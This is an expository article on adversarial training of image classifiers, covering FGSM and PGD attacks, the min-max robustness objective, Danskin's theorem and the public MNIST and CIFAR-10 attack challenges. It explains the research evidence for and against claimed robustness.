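# Adversarial Training Against Strong Attacks, Certified Robustness and the Cost of Both in Image Classifiers

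## Small perturbations and how robustness is measured (to 2016)

Adversarial training is a method for making image classifiers resistant to deliberate tampering. During training, an attack algorithm alters images to mislead the classifier as much as possible, and the classifier learns from the altered images instead of, or alongside, the originals. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) described the weakness that this method addresses. A network that recognises images almost perfectly can give a wrong answer after a change to the pixels too faint for a person to see. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) argued that training against a strong enough attack opens a way to networks with guaranteed robustness. This claim needs care, because a network may still have failures that the attack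 did not find.

### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image classifier computes one score for each class from an image's pixel values, and its answer is the class with the highest score. In a neural network, a chain of layers computes these scores. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple non-linear function to each sum z, often max(0, z). The loss measures how badly the network does on one image whose correct label is known. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class, so it is close to zero for a confident right answer and very large for a confident wrong one.

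Training computes the gradient of the loss, meaning its rate of change with respect to each weight, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The same calculus gives the input gradient, the rate of change with respect to each pixel, which an attacker can use to choose which pixels to brighten and which to darken. The MIT lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks* (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018) describe training as minimising the loss over the weights with the images fixed, and an attack as maximising the loss over the image with the weights fixed.

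Most of the experiments use two small collections of images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. MNIST contains greyscale images of handwritten digits from 0 to 9, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image is 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 contains colour pictures in ten classes, including airplanes, frogs, ships and trucks. Each picture is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. By convention, all these numbers run from 0 to 1.

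### Adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues named images altered slightly to make a classifier fail "adversarial examples". To find one, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network give a chosen wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used L-BFGS, a standard optimisation routine, to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong label. They adjusted the weighting until they had about the smallest change that worked.

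Szegedy and colleagues tried this on an MNIST network with two hidden layers of 100 units and a test error of 1.64%. An average distortion of 0.058 (root mean square per pixel) reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, nearly twice as strong, caused no errors on those images. Small distortions therefore fool the network only in particular directions, which random noise almost never hits. The distortions also affected a second network, which they trained on a separate half of the data. It misclassified 43% of test images altered to fool the first network, with the distortion enlarged to 0.1, compared with 2.7% of images with random noise of that size.

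Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed the weakness to networks behaving too much like linear functions, in which many tiny changes add up. They defined "tiny" with a limit that has since become standard, under which an attacker may change any or all of an image's pixels, each by at most ε. The set of all images within this limit is called the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around the original image.

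Take a linear classifier with two classes. Its score is the sum of each pixel times its weight, plus a constant, and it answers correctly when the score is positive. Changing pixel i by δᵢ changes the score by wᵢδᵢ. The most harmful choice is to move each pixel by the full ε against the sign of its weight, which lowers the score by ε|wᵢ| per pixel and in total by

ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

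With 784 weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.1, each pixel contributes only 0.001, yet the score falls by 0.784, so an image that scored 0.7 is now misclassified. The drop is exact as long as no pixel is pushed outside the range 0 to 1. If the attacker chose the direction of each change at random, the contributions would mostly cancel and the score would typically shift by about 0.028, which is smaller by a factor of 28, the square root of 784. The effect grows with the number of pixels. With 3,072 weights of the same size, a radius of 8/255, less than a third of 0.1, lowers the score by 0.96. Goodfellow and colleagues found the same effect on real digits. Their linear classifier for telling 3s from 7s had an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% under the worst perturbation with ε = 0.25.

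The usual radii are 0.1 and 0.3 on MNIST, and 2/255 and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Screens and cameras commonly store brightness in 256 steps, so 8/255 means that each colour value may change by up to eight steps. MNIST allows much larger changes because its pixels are nearly all black or white, and people can still read a digit after its pixels have shifted by a quarter of the range. The radius has a ceiling because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell what it showed.

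The ball is a convention about what the attacker may do. It leaves out small rotations and shifts, which people also hardly notice. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, treats it as a threat model rather than a full account of which images look alike. Its merit is that it is exact, so two groups that test a network at ε = 8/255 allow the attacker the same set of perturbations.

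### Lower bounds, upper bounds and three accuracies

For an image x with correct label y, and a network with weights θ, the true worst-case loss is

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i.

For a linear classifier, the formula above gives the maximum loss over the ball directly. For a neural network, the loss varies over the ball in a complicated way, and finding its exact maximum is computationally hard. Exact methods exist, but the online tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* rules them out for training because they would have to solve an integer program, with as many variables as the network has hidden units, for every image on every pass through the data.

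That leaves two ways to approximate the maximum. An attack searches the ball and returns the worst image it finds. The loss on that image cannot exceed the maximum, so it is a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A relaxation replaces the set of outputs the network can produce with a larger set that is easier to describe, and takes the worst point in it. Because the larger set contains every real output, the loss at that point is an upper bound.

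A toy case shows both. Let the logit margin, the score of the correct class minus the score of another class, be 1.5 − max(0, δ) − max(0, −δ), where δ ranges from −1 to 1. The prediction is correct when the margin is positive. The true minimum is 0.5, at δ = −1 and δ = 1, so the prediction is safe. An attack that stops at δ = 0.5 finds a margin of 1.0, which makes the network look safer than it is. A crude relaxation uses only the fact that each max term lies between 0 and 1, and subtracts 1 for each. The resulting lower bound of −0.5 is too low to prove the prediction safe, because it allows both terms to be 1 at once, which no single δ can produce. Zhao states the general rule that a relaxation may include such impossible combinations but must include every possible one.

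Szegedy and colleagues had already calculated upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier of the time, could amplify a change in its input. They noted that small bounds would guarantee that no adversarial examples exist. But the bounds for the eight layers ranged from 2.75 to 11, and their product is about 790,000, far too large to rule out adversarial examples.

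The two kinds of bound lead to different measures of a network's performance. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after a named attack. Certified accuracy is the share for which a proof shows that no image in the ball changes the correct answer. Between the last two lies the number that everyone would like to have, the true robust accuracy: the share of test images that no allowed perturbation can turn into an error. If a proof covers an image, no perturbation can break it; and if no perturbation can break it, no attack will. Counting images gives

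certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

Suppose a network classifies 95 of 100 test images correctly, 50 of those are still classified correctly under an attack, and a verifier (a program that searches for proofs of robustness) succeeds on 30. The true robust accuracy is then between 30% and 50%. A better attack can lower the upper bound and a better verifier can raise the lower one, with no change to the network. Robust accuracy also cannot exceed clean accuracy, here 95%, because an attacker can leave an image unchanged. If accuracy under an attack is higher than clean accuracy, the attack is less effective than leaving the images unchanged, which turned out to matter in practice.

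### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues turned their linear argument into an attack. Close to a given image, the loss is approximately a linear function of the pixels, with the input gradient in the role of the weights. So the attacker computes that gradient once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It would find the exact maximum if the loss were linear over the ball. On a neural network it gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, but it was enough to defeat ordinary networks. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, it gave one network an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Mądry and colleagues later found that FGSM with ε = 0.3 reduced an ordinarily trained MNIST network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%.

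### Training on one-step attacks

Szegedy and colleagues had mixed adversarial examples into the training data and lowered the test error of a small MNIST network from 1.6% to below 1.2%, but their search for these examples was slow. FGSM needs only one extra gradient, so Goodfellow and colleagues could generate new examples against the current weights at every training step. They trained on the average of two losses, one on the original image and one on its FGSM version. The error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and using a larger network also lowered the error on unaltered digits, to 0.78%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error on FGSM images between 86% and 90%, so the gain came from choosing the direction of the change.

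All of this tested a network against the attack used to train it, which is an undemanding test. In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and replaced half of each training batch with attacked images. Their main attack was a variant of FGSM that steps towards the class the network considers least likely. They also tested the network against iterated attacks, which take many small gradient steps and clip the image back into the ball after each. At ε = 16/255 these attacks took 20 steps of 1/255. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack behind the 2017 claim, works in the same way.

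| ImageNet accuracy, ε = 16/255 | Ordinary training | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step, least likely class | 29.5% | 73.9% |
| Iterated, least likely class | 0.7% | 1.5% |
| Iterated, away from the correct class | 25.9% | 23.2% |

The network appeared almost fully robust to a one-step attack and lost less than one percentage point of clean accuracy. It did no better than an undefended network against a 20-step attack. The 73.9% accuracy under the one-step attack was a valid upper bound on true robust accuracy, but it was too loose to be useful because the true figure was at most 1.5%.

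A network trained on plain FGSM classified 76.6% of unaltered images correctly but 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8/255. Kurakin and colleagues called this higher accuracy on attacked images label leaking. They explained that FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and the step is so simple and regular that the network can learn to infer the label from it. The effect vanished when they used attacks that do not need the correct label, and they advised against measuring robustness with FGSM. Their explanation may be incomplete, because *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) describes the same effect without the use of true labels. It suggests that training bends the loss near each image until a full step along the gradient lowers the loss instead of raising it.

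Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) gave a more general account along those lines in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. A network can achieve a low loss on one-step examples either by becoming robust or by developing a loss surface so sharply curved near each image that the gradient there points in a direction unhelpful to an attacker. Training rewards both equally. In the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained, the directions of the one-step attack and a many-step attack had an average similarity of 0.02 (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones), compared with 0.13 in an ordinary network. The trained network's gradients were larger than the ordinary network's, so the loss had not simply gone flat. The clearest sign was that one-step perturbations computed from the trained network's own gradient caused errors on 26.6% of images, while those computed on a different,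 undefended network caused errors on 36.3%. If the trained network's gradients were informative, the attack that used them should have been the stronger one.

One-step training has some use at small radii, where, as Mądry and colleagues observed, the loss is often close enough to linear for one step to land near the many-step result. For larger radii, the obvious remedy was to train on iterated attacks, which Kurakin and colleagues also tried. This took a lot of computation, lowered accuracy on unaltered images and produced no measurable robustness. They suspected that much larger networks might be necessary.

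## Training against multi-step attacks (2017)

Kurakin and colleagues had trained networks on multi-step attacks and found no measurable benefit. In June 2017 Mądry and colleagues reported that such training did help on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They trained networks only on images that a multi-step attack had altered, and these networks kept much of their accuracy under that attack and the others the group tried. Their argument starts with a formula for what a robust classifier should achieve, before they choose an attack.

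### The min-max objective

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on images as they come. Mądry and colleagues substituted the worst-case loss over the ℓ∞ ball around each image. The goal is then to find weights θ that minimise

ρ(θ) = E [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with the maximum over all allowed perturbations δ.

Here E is the average over the images x and labels y that the classifier will meet, which training estimates from the images it has. Mądry and colleagues call ρ(θ) the adversarial loss. It can rank networks differently from the ordinary loss. Suppose network A has an average loss of 0.05 on unaltered images and 4.0 on the worst images in the balls around them, while network B has 0.30 and 0.60. Network A is better under the ordinary objective but much worse under the new one.

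The formula nests two problems. The inner problem, the attack, is to find the perturbation of an image that raises the loss most. The outer problem, training, is to adjust the weights to make these worst losses small on average. Because the maximum is inside the minimum, the attacker knows the weights before choosing a perturbation, so keeping them secret does not count as a defence.

Min-max problems of this kind go back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published on them from 1939. Mądry and colleagues credit three groups with formulating one for adversarial examples in 2015. All three treated the loss as linear around the image and took a single step, much as FGSM does. FGSM training can be seen as pursuing the same objective with a poor solver for the inner problem, so its collapse under iterated attacks is to be expected. The new claim in 2017 was that a better solver exists and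 is good enough in practice.

### Projected gradient descent

That solver is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It repeats a small version of the FGSM step and corrects the image after each one:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) ).

The step size α is smaller than ε, and the projection Π moves any image outside the ball to the nearest point inside it. This is easy for the ℓ∞ ball because each pixel has its own limits, which are its original value plus or minus ε. A pixel beyond either limit is set to that limit. Programs also keep every pixel between 0 and 1. The method is called descent because it descends the negative of the loss, which is the same as climbing the loss.

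The settings for CIFAR-10 were ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255. A pixel with an original value of 100/255 can therefore end anywhere from 92/255 to 108/255. PGD starts at a random point in the ε-ball, which might put the pixel at 105/255.

| In units of 1/255 | Sign of the gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | – | – | 105 |
| Step 1 | + | 107 | 107 |
| Step 2 | + | 109 | 108 |
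| Step 3 | − | 106 | 106 |

The second step overshoots the limit, and the projection brings the pixel back to 108. The sign of the gradient for this pixel changes before the third step, which can happen because all the other pixels have changed too and PGD computes a new gradient at the new image. FGSM would have computed one gradient at the original image and moved this pixel directly to 92 or 108.

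Because the attack uses only the sign of the gradient, each step moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by exactly α, however small that gradient is. Mądry and colleagues chose the sign because it makes the step size easier to set. A pixel can travel at most α times the number of steps. Seven steps of 2/255 cover 14/255, while the ball is 16/255 wide, so a pixel that starts near one edge cannot quite reach the other. On MNIST, 40 steps of 0.01 cover 0.4, while the ball is 0.6 wide. For some later tests, Mądry and colleagues took 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, a total of 2.5ε, which is enough for a pixel to cross the ball's full width of 2ε and still move along the boundary.

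The random start matters because the gradient at the original image can be misleading, as one-step training had shown. It also means that PGD attacks each image from a new point on every pass through the training data. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in restarting several times per image within one pass.

### The training loop and Danskin's theorem

Training alternates between the two problems. In outline, following the lecture notes by Mądry and colleagues:

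1. Draw a batch of training images with their labels.
2. For each image, choose a random starting point in its ball and run k steps of PGD against the current weights.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the attacked images, treating those images as fixed.
4. Move the weights a small distance against this gradient.
5. Go back to step 1 with the next batch.

Training uses the unaltered images only as centres for the balls and never includes them in the loss. With k PGD steps, each batch needs k + 1 forward and backward passes instead of one, so training with seven steps takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training.

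Step 3 needs a justification. The attacked images depend on the weights, since a slightly different network has a slightly different worst perturbation, and yet the gradient ignores this dependence. Danskin's theorem, a result from 1966 about functions defined as maxima, gives conditions under which ignoring it does no harm. Let φ(θ) be the maximum of g(θ, δ) over a closed and bounded set of perturbations δ, and let the gradient of g in θ exist and vary continuously with both θ and δ. If exactly one perturbation δ* attains the maximum, then

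∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ g(θ, δ*).

The gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at the worst image. For example, take a loss of wδ, with one weight w and one perturbation δ between −1 and 1. The attacker picks δ = 1 when w is positive and δ = −1 when it is negative, so the worst-case loss is |w|. At w = 0.5 the worst perturbation is δ = 1, and the gradient of wδ with respect to w is 1, which is also the slope of |w|. A training step of size 0.1 lowers both w and the worst-case loss from 0.5 to 0.4.

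Neural networks with units that compute max(0, z) do not meet the theorem's conditions, because the gradient of these units jumps at z = 0. Mądry and colleagues thought this harmless, because z is almost never exactly 0 during training.

A more serious gap is that PGD does not find the true maximum. In the toy case at w = 0.5, an attack that stops at δ = 0 gives a gradient of zero, so training does not change w. An attack that stops at δ = −0.2 gives a gradient of −0.2, so training raises w and increases the worst-case loss. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns more generally that a suboptimal solution of the inner problem can yield a useless direction or none at all. Mądry and colleagues gave the partial answer that a local maximum is the true maximum over some smaller region around it, so the theorem justifies the training step if the attacker is confined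 to that region. The step then improves the network against the perturbation that PGD found, but not necessarily against the worst one.

When more than one perturbation attains the maximum, the theorem gives only the slope of the worst-case loss φ in each direction. Moving the weights in direction h changes φ at a rate equal to the largest value of h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ) among all the maximisers δ. The 2018 conference version of the work wrongly concluded from this that a step against the gradient at any one maximiser lowers φ as long as that gradient is not zero. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample in which such a step raises φ however small the learning rate.

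The slides *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game*, by Cevher, who co-wrote that correction, use the toy loss above to make the point. At w = 0 every δ gives a loss of zero, so every δ is a maximiser. Choosing δ = 1 gives a gradient of 1, and a descent step of 0.1 moves w to −0.1 and raises the worst-case loss from 0 to 0.1. The proof of the corollary showed that a step along the gradient raises φ and concluded that the opposite step lowers it. This holds for a smooth function, but not for |w| at 0, where a step in either direction raises the value.

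A gradient step can raise the worst-case loss even when another step would lower it. In the example with only w, no step could have helped, because w = 0 was already the best possible weight. With a second weight u, the loss becomes wδ + 0.2u. If both weights start at zero, lowering u alone would reduce the worst-case loss, but the gradient step at δ = 1 moves the weights to w = −0.1 and u = −0.02, which raises the worst-case loss to 0.096.

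Exact ties may be rare in a real network, but near-ties cause the same problem when steps have a finite size. Cevher shows that PGD runs from different starts end at perturbations that are far apart but have similar losses. Latorre and colleagues built a training method on the corrected reading of the theorem. On CIFAR-10, it gained robustness faster early in training and was more stable. But ordinary PGD training still did better for networks that combine max(0, z) units with batch normalisation, a common rescaling layer, and Latorre and colleagues say current theory cannot explain why.

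Adversarial training may fail to converge even with a perfect attack. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2023) proved this for a linear classifier when attacker and defender take turns giving their best response to each other, although a robust equilibrium exists. Real training takes small steps and does not compute best responses, so the result shows a possible problem more than it describes what happens in practice.

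The main support for the loop is therefore empirical. Mądry and colleagues plotted the loss on attacked training images and saw it fall steadily on both datasets. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also takes the view that the theorem does not strictly apply but the training works, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

### How reliably PGD solves the inner problem

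A falling loss on attacked images is little evidence of robustness if the attack is weak, so it matters how close PGD comes to the maximum loss. The loss over the ball has many peaks, and a method that only climbs can stop at a low one. Earlier researchers had resorted to linear approximations for this reason. Mądry and colleagues measured how much PGD's results varied between starting points, because the results should vary widely if PGD often stopped at low peaks.

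Madry et al. took individual test images and ran PGD 20 times on each, starting from random points in the perturbation ball and taking 100 steps per run. The loss rose quickly, levelled off after a few steps and ended at similar values across the runs. For ordinary networks, these values were in the tens on CIFAR-10 and often higher on MNIST, while for adversarially trained networks they were in single digits or lower. On one CIFAR-10 image, an adversarially trained network's loss stayed around 0.3, so it still gave the correct class a probability of about 74% at the worst points PGD found.

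They then chose five images from each dataset and restarted PGD 100,000 times on each image, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The final losses were narrowly distributed, with no extreme outliers.

The runs did not all reach the same local maximum of the loss. The distances between the end points were close to the expected distance between two random points in the ball, and the directions to them from the original image were nearly at right angles to one another. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss was lower in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point. Some perturbations pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, so a single gradient step from that image would not have reached them. These results suggest that the ball contains a great many separate local maxima with almost equal loss.

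Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss will find much higher loss values than PGD does. Such attacks are called first-order because they use only the first derivative, and PGD would be the universal first-order adversary. If so, a network that withstands PGD will also withstand every other first-order attack. The researchers compared this idea to modern cryptography, which promises security only against opponents who must finish in a reasonable time. Nearly all of machine learning relies on first-order methods, so they thought that a limit to such methods covered the attacks that matter. Attackers who cannot see the weights should be weaker still, though they can estimate gradients by querying the network at nearby points.

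The experiment provides good evidence on a narrow question. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that isolated higher peaks might exist. Restarts can reliably find a peak only if enough starting points lead to it. If only 0.003% do, 100,000 random starts will all miss it about one time in twenty. In a ball with 784 or 3,072 dimensions, a region far smaller than that can still contain an enormous number of images. All the restarts also used the same algorithm and loss function, and five images are a small sample of a dataset. The experiment shows that PGD gives consistent results across restarts, but comparing it with other methods requires running other attacks.

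### Network size

A good solver for both problems would not guarantee a robust network, because the smallest adversarial loss that a given network can reach may still be large. Mądry and colleagues expected network size to matter because robust classification requires a more complicated decision boundary. For example, suppose a straight line separates two groups of points in a plane. If a square around each point represents its ball, some squares will cross the line. Separating the whole squares may need a boundary with too many bends for a small network to represent.

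On MNIST they began with a network that had two convolutional layers of 2 and 4 filters and a hidden layer of 64 units, then doubled its size repeatedly until it was 16 times as large. (A filter is a small pattern of weights that the network applies at every position of the image.) With ordinary training, even the small versions learned to read digits. Under PGD training at ε = 0.3, the small versions ended up giving the same class for every image.

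A collapsed network that ignores the image and gives each of ten digits a probability of 10% has a loss of ln 10, about 2.30, on every image, and no perturbation can raise it. If the network cannot represent any rule with a lower worst-case loss, this constant prediction is the minimum. The adversarial loss fell as the networks grew, which agrees with the suspicion of Kurakin and colleagues that their ImageNet networks had been too small, although the new results came from much smaller images.

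For CIFAR-10 they compared a standard residual network, which they called "simple", with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. They trained each network in three ways and tested it at ε = 8/255. The last column gives the loss on the images each network trained on, attacked or not.

| Training | Network | Unaltered | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Simple | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% | 0.0036 |
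| Ordinary | Wide | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% | 0.0037 |
| FGSM | Simple | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0115 |
| FGSM | Wide | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0056 |
| PGD | Simple | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% | 1.11 |
| PGD | Wide | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% | 0.0218 |

Both FGSM-trained networks show the label leaking described earlier, and PGD fools them on every image. With PGD training, the wider network fit the attacked training images much better than the narrower one, with a training loss about 50 times lower. On new images, clean accuracy rose by nearly eight percentage points, but accuracy under PGD rose by only two.

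### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The main MNIST network was of moderate size, with convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters and a hidden layer of 1,024 units. Mądry and colleagues trained it at ε = 0.3 with 40 PGD steps of size 0.01. It classified 98.8% of unaltered test digits correctly, only 0.4 percentage points less than the same network with ordinary training. They then attacked it with full knowledge of its weights. In attacks with restarts, an image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly in every run.

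| Attack on the MNIST network, ε = 0.3 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 95.6% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 93.2% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 91.8% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 20 restarts | 90.4% |
| PGD, 100 steps, 20 restarts | 89.3% |

A 40-step PGD attack on the logit margin instead of the cross-entropy, an idea from the security researchers Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, reduced accuracy to 94.0%. Attacks computed on other networks and transferred to this one never reduced it below 95%. These figures fit the conjecture that PGD is the strongest attack of its kind. However, extra steps and restarts lowered accuracy by almost four percentage points, which weakens the argument because the restarts were supposed to end at nearly the same loss. For an image close to the decision boundary, a small difference in loss can change the predicted class.

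Mądry and colleagues invited others to find stronger attacks. *MNIST challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) is a web page that publicly ranks attacks on a second network, built and trained the same way as this one. By August 2021, the strongest attack listed had reduced that network's accuracy only to 88.00%.

The MNIST network was small enough for Mądry and colleagues to inspect its weights. The first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of those had a single non-zero weight. Such a filter computes max(0, ax − b) for each pixel x, with fixed numbers a and b, and so acts as a threshold. If the threshold is 0.4, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 and the output remains exactly zero, but raising it by ε = 0.45 changes the output. Thresholding suits MNIST, where nearly all pixels are black or white, and it probably explains why accuracy drops sharply just above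 the training radius of 0.3. On CIFAR-10, where pixels take all values, accuracy declines smoothly with the radius. When they built the thresholds and the other defensive features they had seen in the network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled the resulting network on every test image.

The thresholds also exposed a limit of PGD. Besides the ℓ∞ ball, the group tested perturbations limited by Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. PGD found hardly any errors on the MNIST network even at a length of 4.5, which allows changes large enough to confuse people. The 2018 version presented this as significant resistance, but Mądry and colleagues withdrew that interpretation in the 2019 revision. A threshold that outputs zero has a gradient of zero, so PGD cannot tell which way to change the image. An attack that used only the network's answers and no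 gradients showed that the network was much more fragile. This is consistent with the conjecture, which covers only attacks that use gradients, but it shows that a network can withstand such attacks because its gradients are uninformative.

CIFAR-10 was harder. The wide network, trained at ε = 8/255 with 7 PGD steps, classified 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 50.0% under 7 steps of PGD and 45.8% under 20 steps, compared with 3.5% for an undefended network under the same 20-step attack. A 30-step attack on the logit margin reduced accuracy to 46.8%. Attacks made without access to the weights were less effective, and the best of them, computed on an independently trained copy, reduced accuracy to 64.2%. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

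### What would count as a guarantee

The preprint's abstract describes a concrete security guarantee "that would protect against any adversary". The abstract of the 2018 conference version limits the protection to "a well-defined class of adversaries". The narrower wording fits the evidence better, though the broader wording is correct in a sense.

If a network's cross-entropy loss on an image is below ln 2, about 0.693, it gives the correct class a probability above one half and so classifies the image correctly. If the true maximum of the loss over the ball around an image is below 0.693, the network classifies every image in that ball correctly, and no attack within the radius can succeed, whether or not it uses gradients. Because losses are never negative, the share of images whose worst-case loss reaches 0.693 is at most ρ(θ)/0.693, where ρ(θ) is the average worst-case loss. For the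 wide CIFAR-10 network, a true adversarial loss of 0.0218 on the training images would mean that at least 96.8% of them are safe from every allowed perturbation.

But 0.0218 is the average loss at the points PGD found, so it is only a lower bound on the true average worst-case loss. Inferring robustness from such a bound can be badly wrong, as the wide network trained with FGSM shows. Its training loss was even lower, at 0.0056, and if FGSM had found the true maxima, at least 99.2% of the training images would have been safe. Yet its accuracy on the test images was 95.1% under FGSM and zero under PGD. A small loss under PGD is much better evidence of robustness than a small loss under FGSM, because PGD searches more thoroughly and other attacks had failed to beat it by much. Proving robustness, however, requires an upper bound on the inner maximum, and attempts to compute such bounds for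 these networks ran into difficulties.

Robustness may also fail to carry over to new images. The MNIST network and the wide CIFAR-10 network both reached 100% accuracy on their training images under the PGD attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues took this as a sign that optimisation is not the obstacle. On CIFAR-10 test images, however, accuracy under attack was about 50%. Even a proof of robustness for every training image would therefore be weak evidence of robustness on the images a classifier is given in use.

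Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, raised an objection that would stand even if PGD solved the inner problem exactly. An attacker wants a wrong answer, but the network may still classify the image with the highest cross-entropy correctly. Suppose that a task has ten classes and the ball around an image contains two candidates. On the first, the network gives the correct class 11%, one other class 9% and the remaining eight 10% each, so its answer is correct but the loss is 2.21. On the second, it gives the correct class 49% and a wrong class 51%, so its answer is wrong but the loss is only 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy picks the first image, and the tester records that the network withstood the attack, even though the second image would have fooled it.

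Robey and colleagues conclude that the use of cross-entropy "voids all guarantees" on the robustness of the trained classifier. This is too strong for images whose true worst-case loss is below 0.693, which the argument above still covers. It holds for the other images, where a high loss does not show that an error exists and training may use the wrong perturbation. They propose giving the attacker and the defender different objectives. For each wrong class, the attacker maximises that class's score minus the correct class's score, then keeps the perturbation with the largest difference. If the true maximum of that difference is positive, the perturbation that attains it causes an error, and if it is negative, no perturbation in the ball does. The defender still minimises cross-entropy, at the perturbation the attacker chose. The attacker now maximises the right quantity, but its gradient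 steps can still stop short of the maximum.

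## Stronger attacks test the trained networks (2017 to 2026)

### The public challenges

The 2017 networks had no proof of robustness, so the case for them rested on failed attacks, nearly all of which Mądry and colleagues had run themselves. In June and July 2017 they opened two public challenges. For the first, they published the architecture and training code of an MNIST network but kept its weights secret. Entrants submitted altered copies of the 10,000 test digits, with no pixel changed by more than 0.3, and the organisers counted how many the secret network still classified correctly. *CIFAR10 challenge* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) set the same task with a pixel limit of 8/255.

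Entrants could only attack their own networks and hope that the same perturbations would fool the target. The organisers' best attack had reduced MNIST accuracy to 96.08%. Within a week, Florian Tramèr lowered it to 93.54% by running PGD against three adversarially trained copies, and by September the lowest accuracy was 92.76%. On CIFAR-10, no listed attack lowered accuracy below the organisers' own 63.39%.

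The organisers released the weights in October and December 2017, so attackers could compute gradients on the real networks. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) showed how PGD can miss an error even when the scores are linear. Suppose there are three classes, of which class 0 is correct, and one pixel that can shift by δ between −1 and 1. Class 1 trails class 0 by 0.6 − 0.5δ, and class 2 trails it by 0.6 + 0.8δ. Only class 2 can overtake class 0, and it is ahead at δ = −1. From any positive start, an attack that raises whichever wrong class is closer to class 0 will move to δ = 1 and stop there, with the answer still correct. With two random starts, the attack finds the error only 75% of the time.

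The remedy, called MultiTargeted, runs PGD separately for each wrong class, as Robey and colleagues later proposed for training. It always finds an error in a linear classifier if one exists. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks, but MultiTargeted took first place on both lists.

| Attack with access to the weights | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.36% | 55.55% |
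| PGD, one run | 92.52% | 47.04% |
| PGD with restarts (50 on MNIST, 10 on CIFAR-10) | 89.62% | 45.21% |
| Distributionally Adversarial Attack, August 2018 | 88.79% | 44.71% |
| MultiTargeted, August 2019 | 88.36% | 44.03% |
| Guided Local Attack, August 2021 | 88.00% | – |

These scores support the conjecture that no gradient attack does much better than PGD. Restarts lowered the MNIST score by almost three percentage points, and nearly four years of outside attacks lowered it by only another 1.6. Gowal and colleagues lowered it to 88.21% with ordinary PGD, just by tuning its settings. The Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered it to 88.25%. If the ball had contained many errors that the network's gradients failed to reveal, a search that ignores gradients should have done noticeably better.

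### Masked gradients

Many other defences of the period did hide their errors in this way. A defence masks gradients when adversarial examples still exist but the gradient no longer leads an attacker to them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that were claimed to withstand attackers with full access to the network. Seven relied on masked gradients. The new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly, within the limits set in each defence's original paper.

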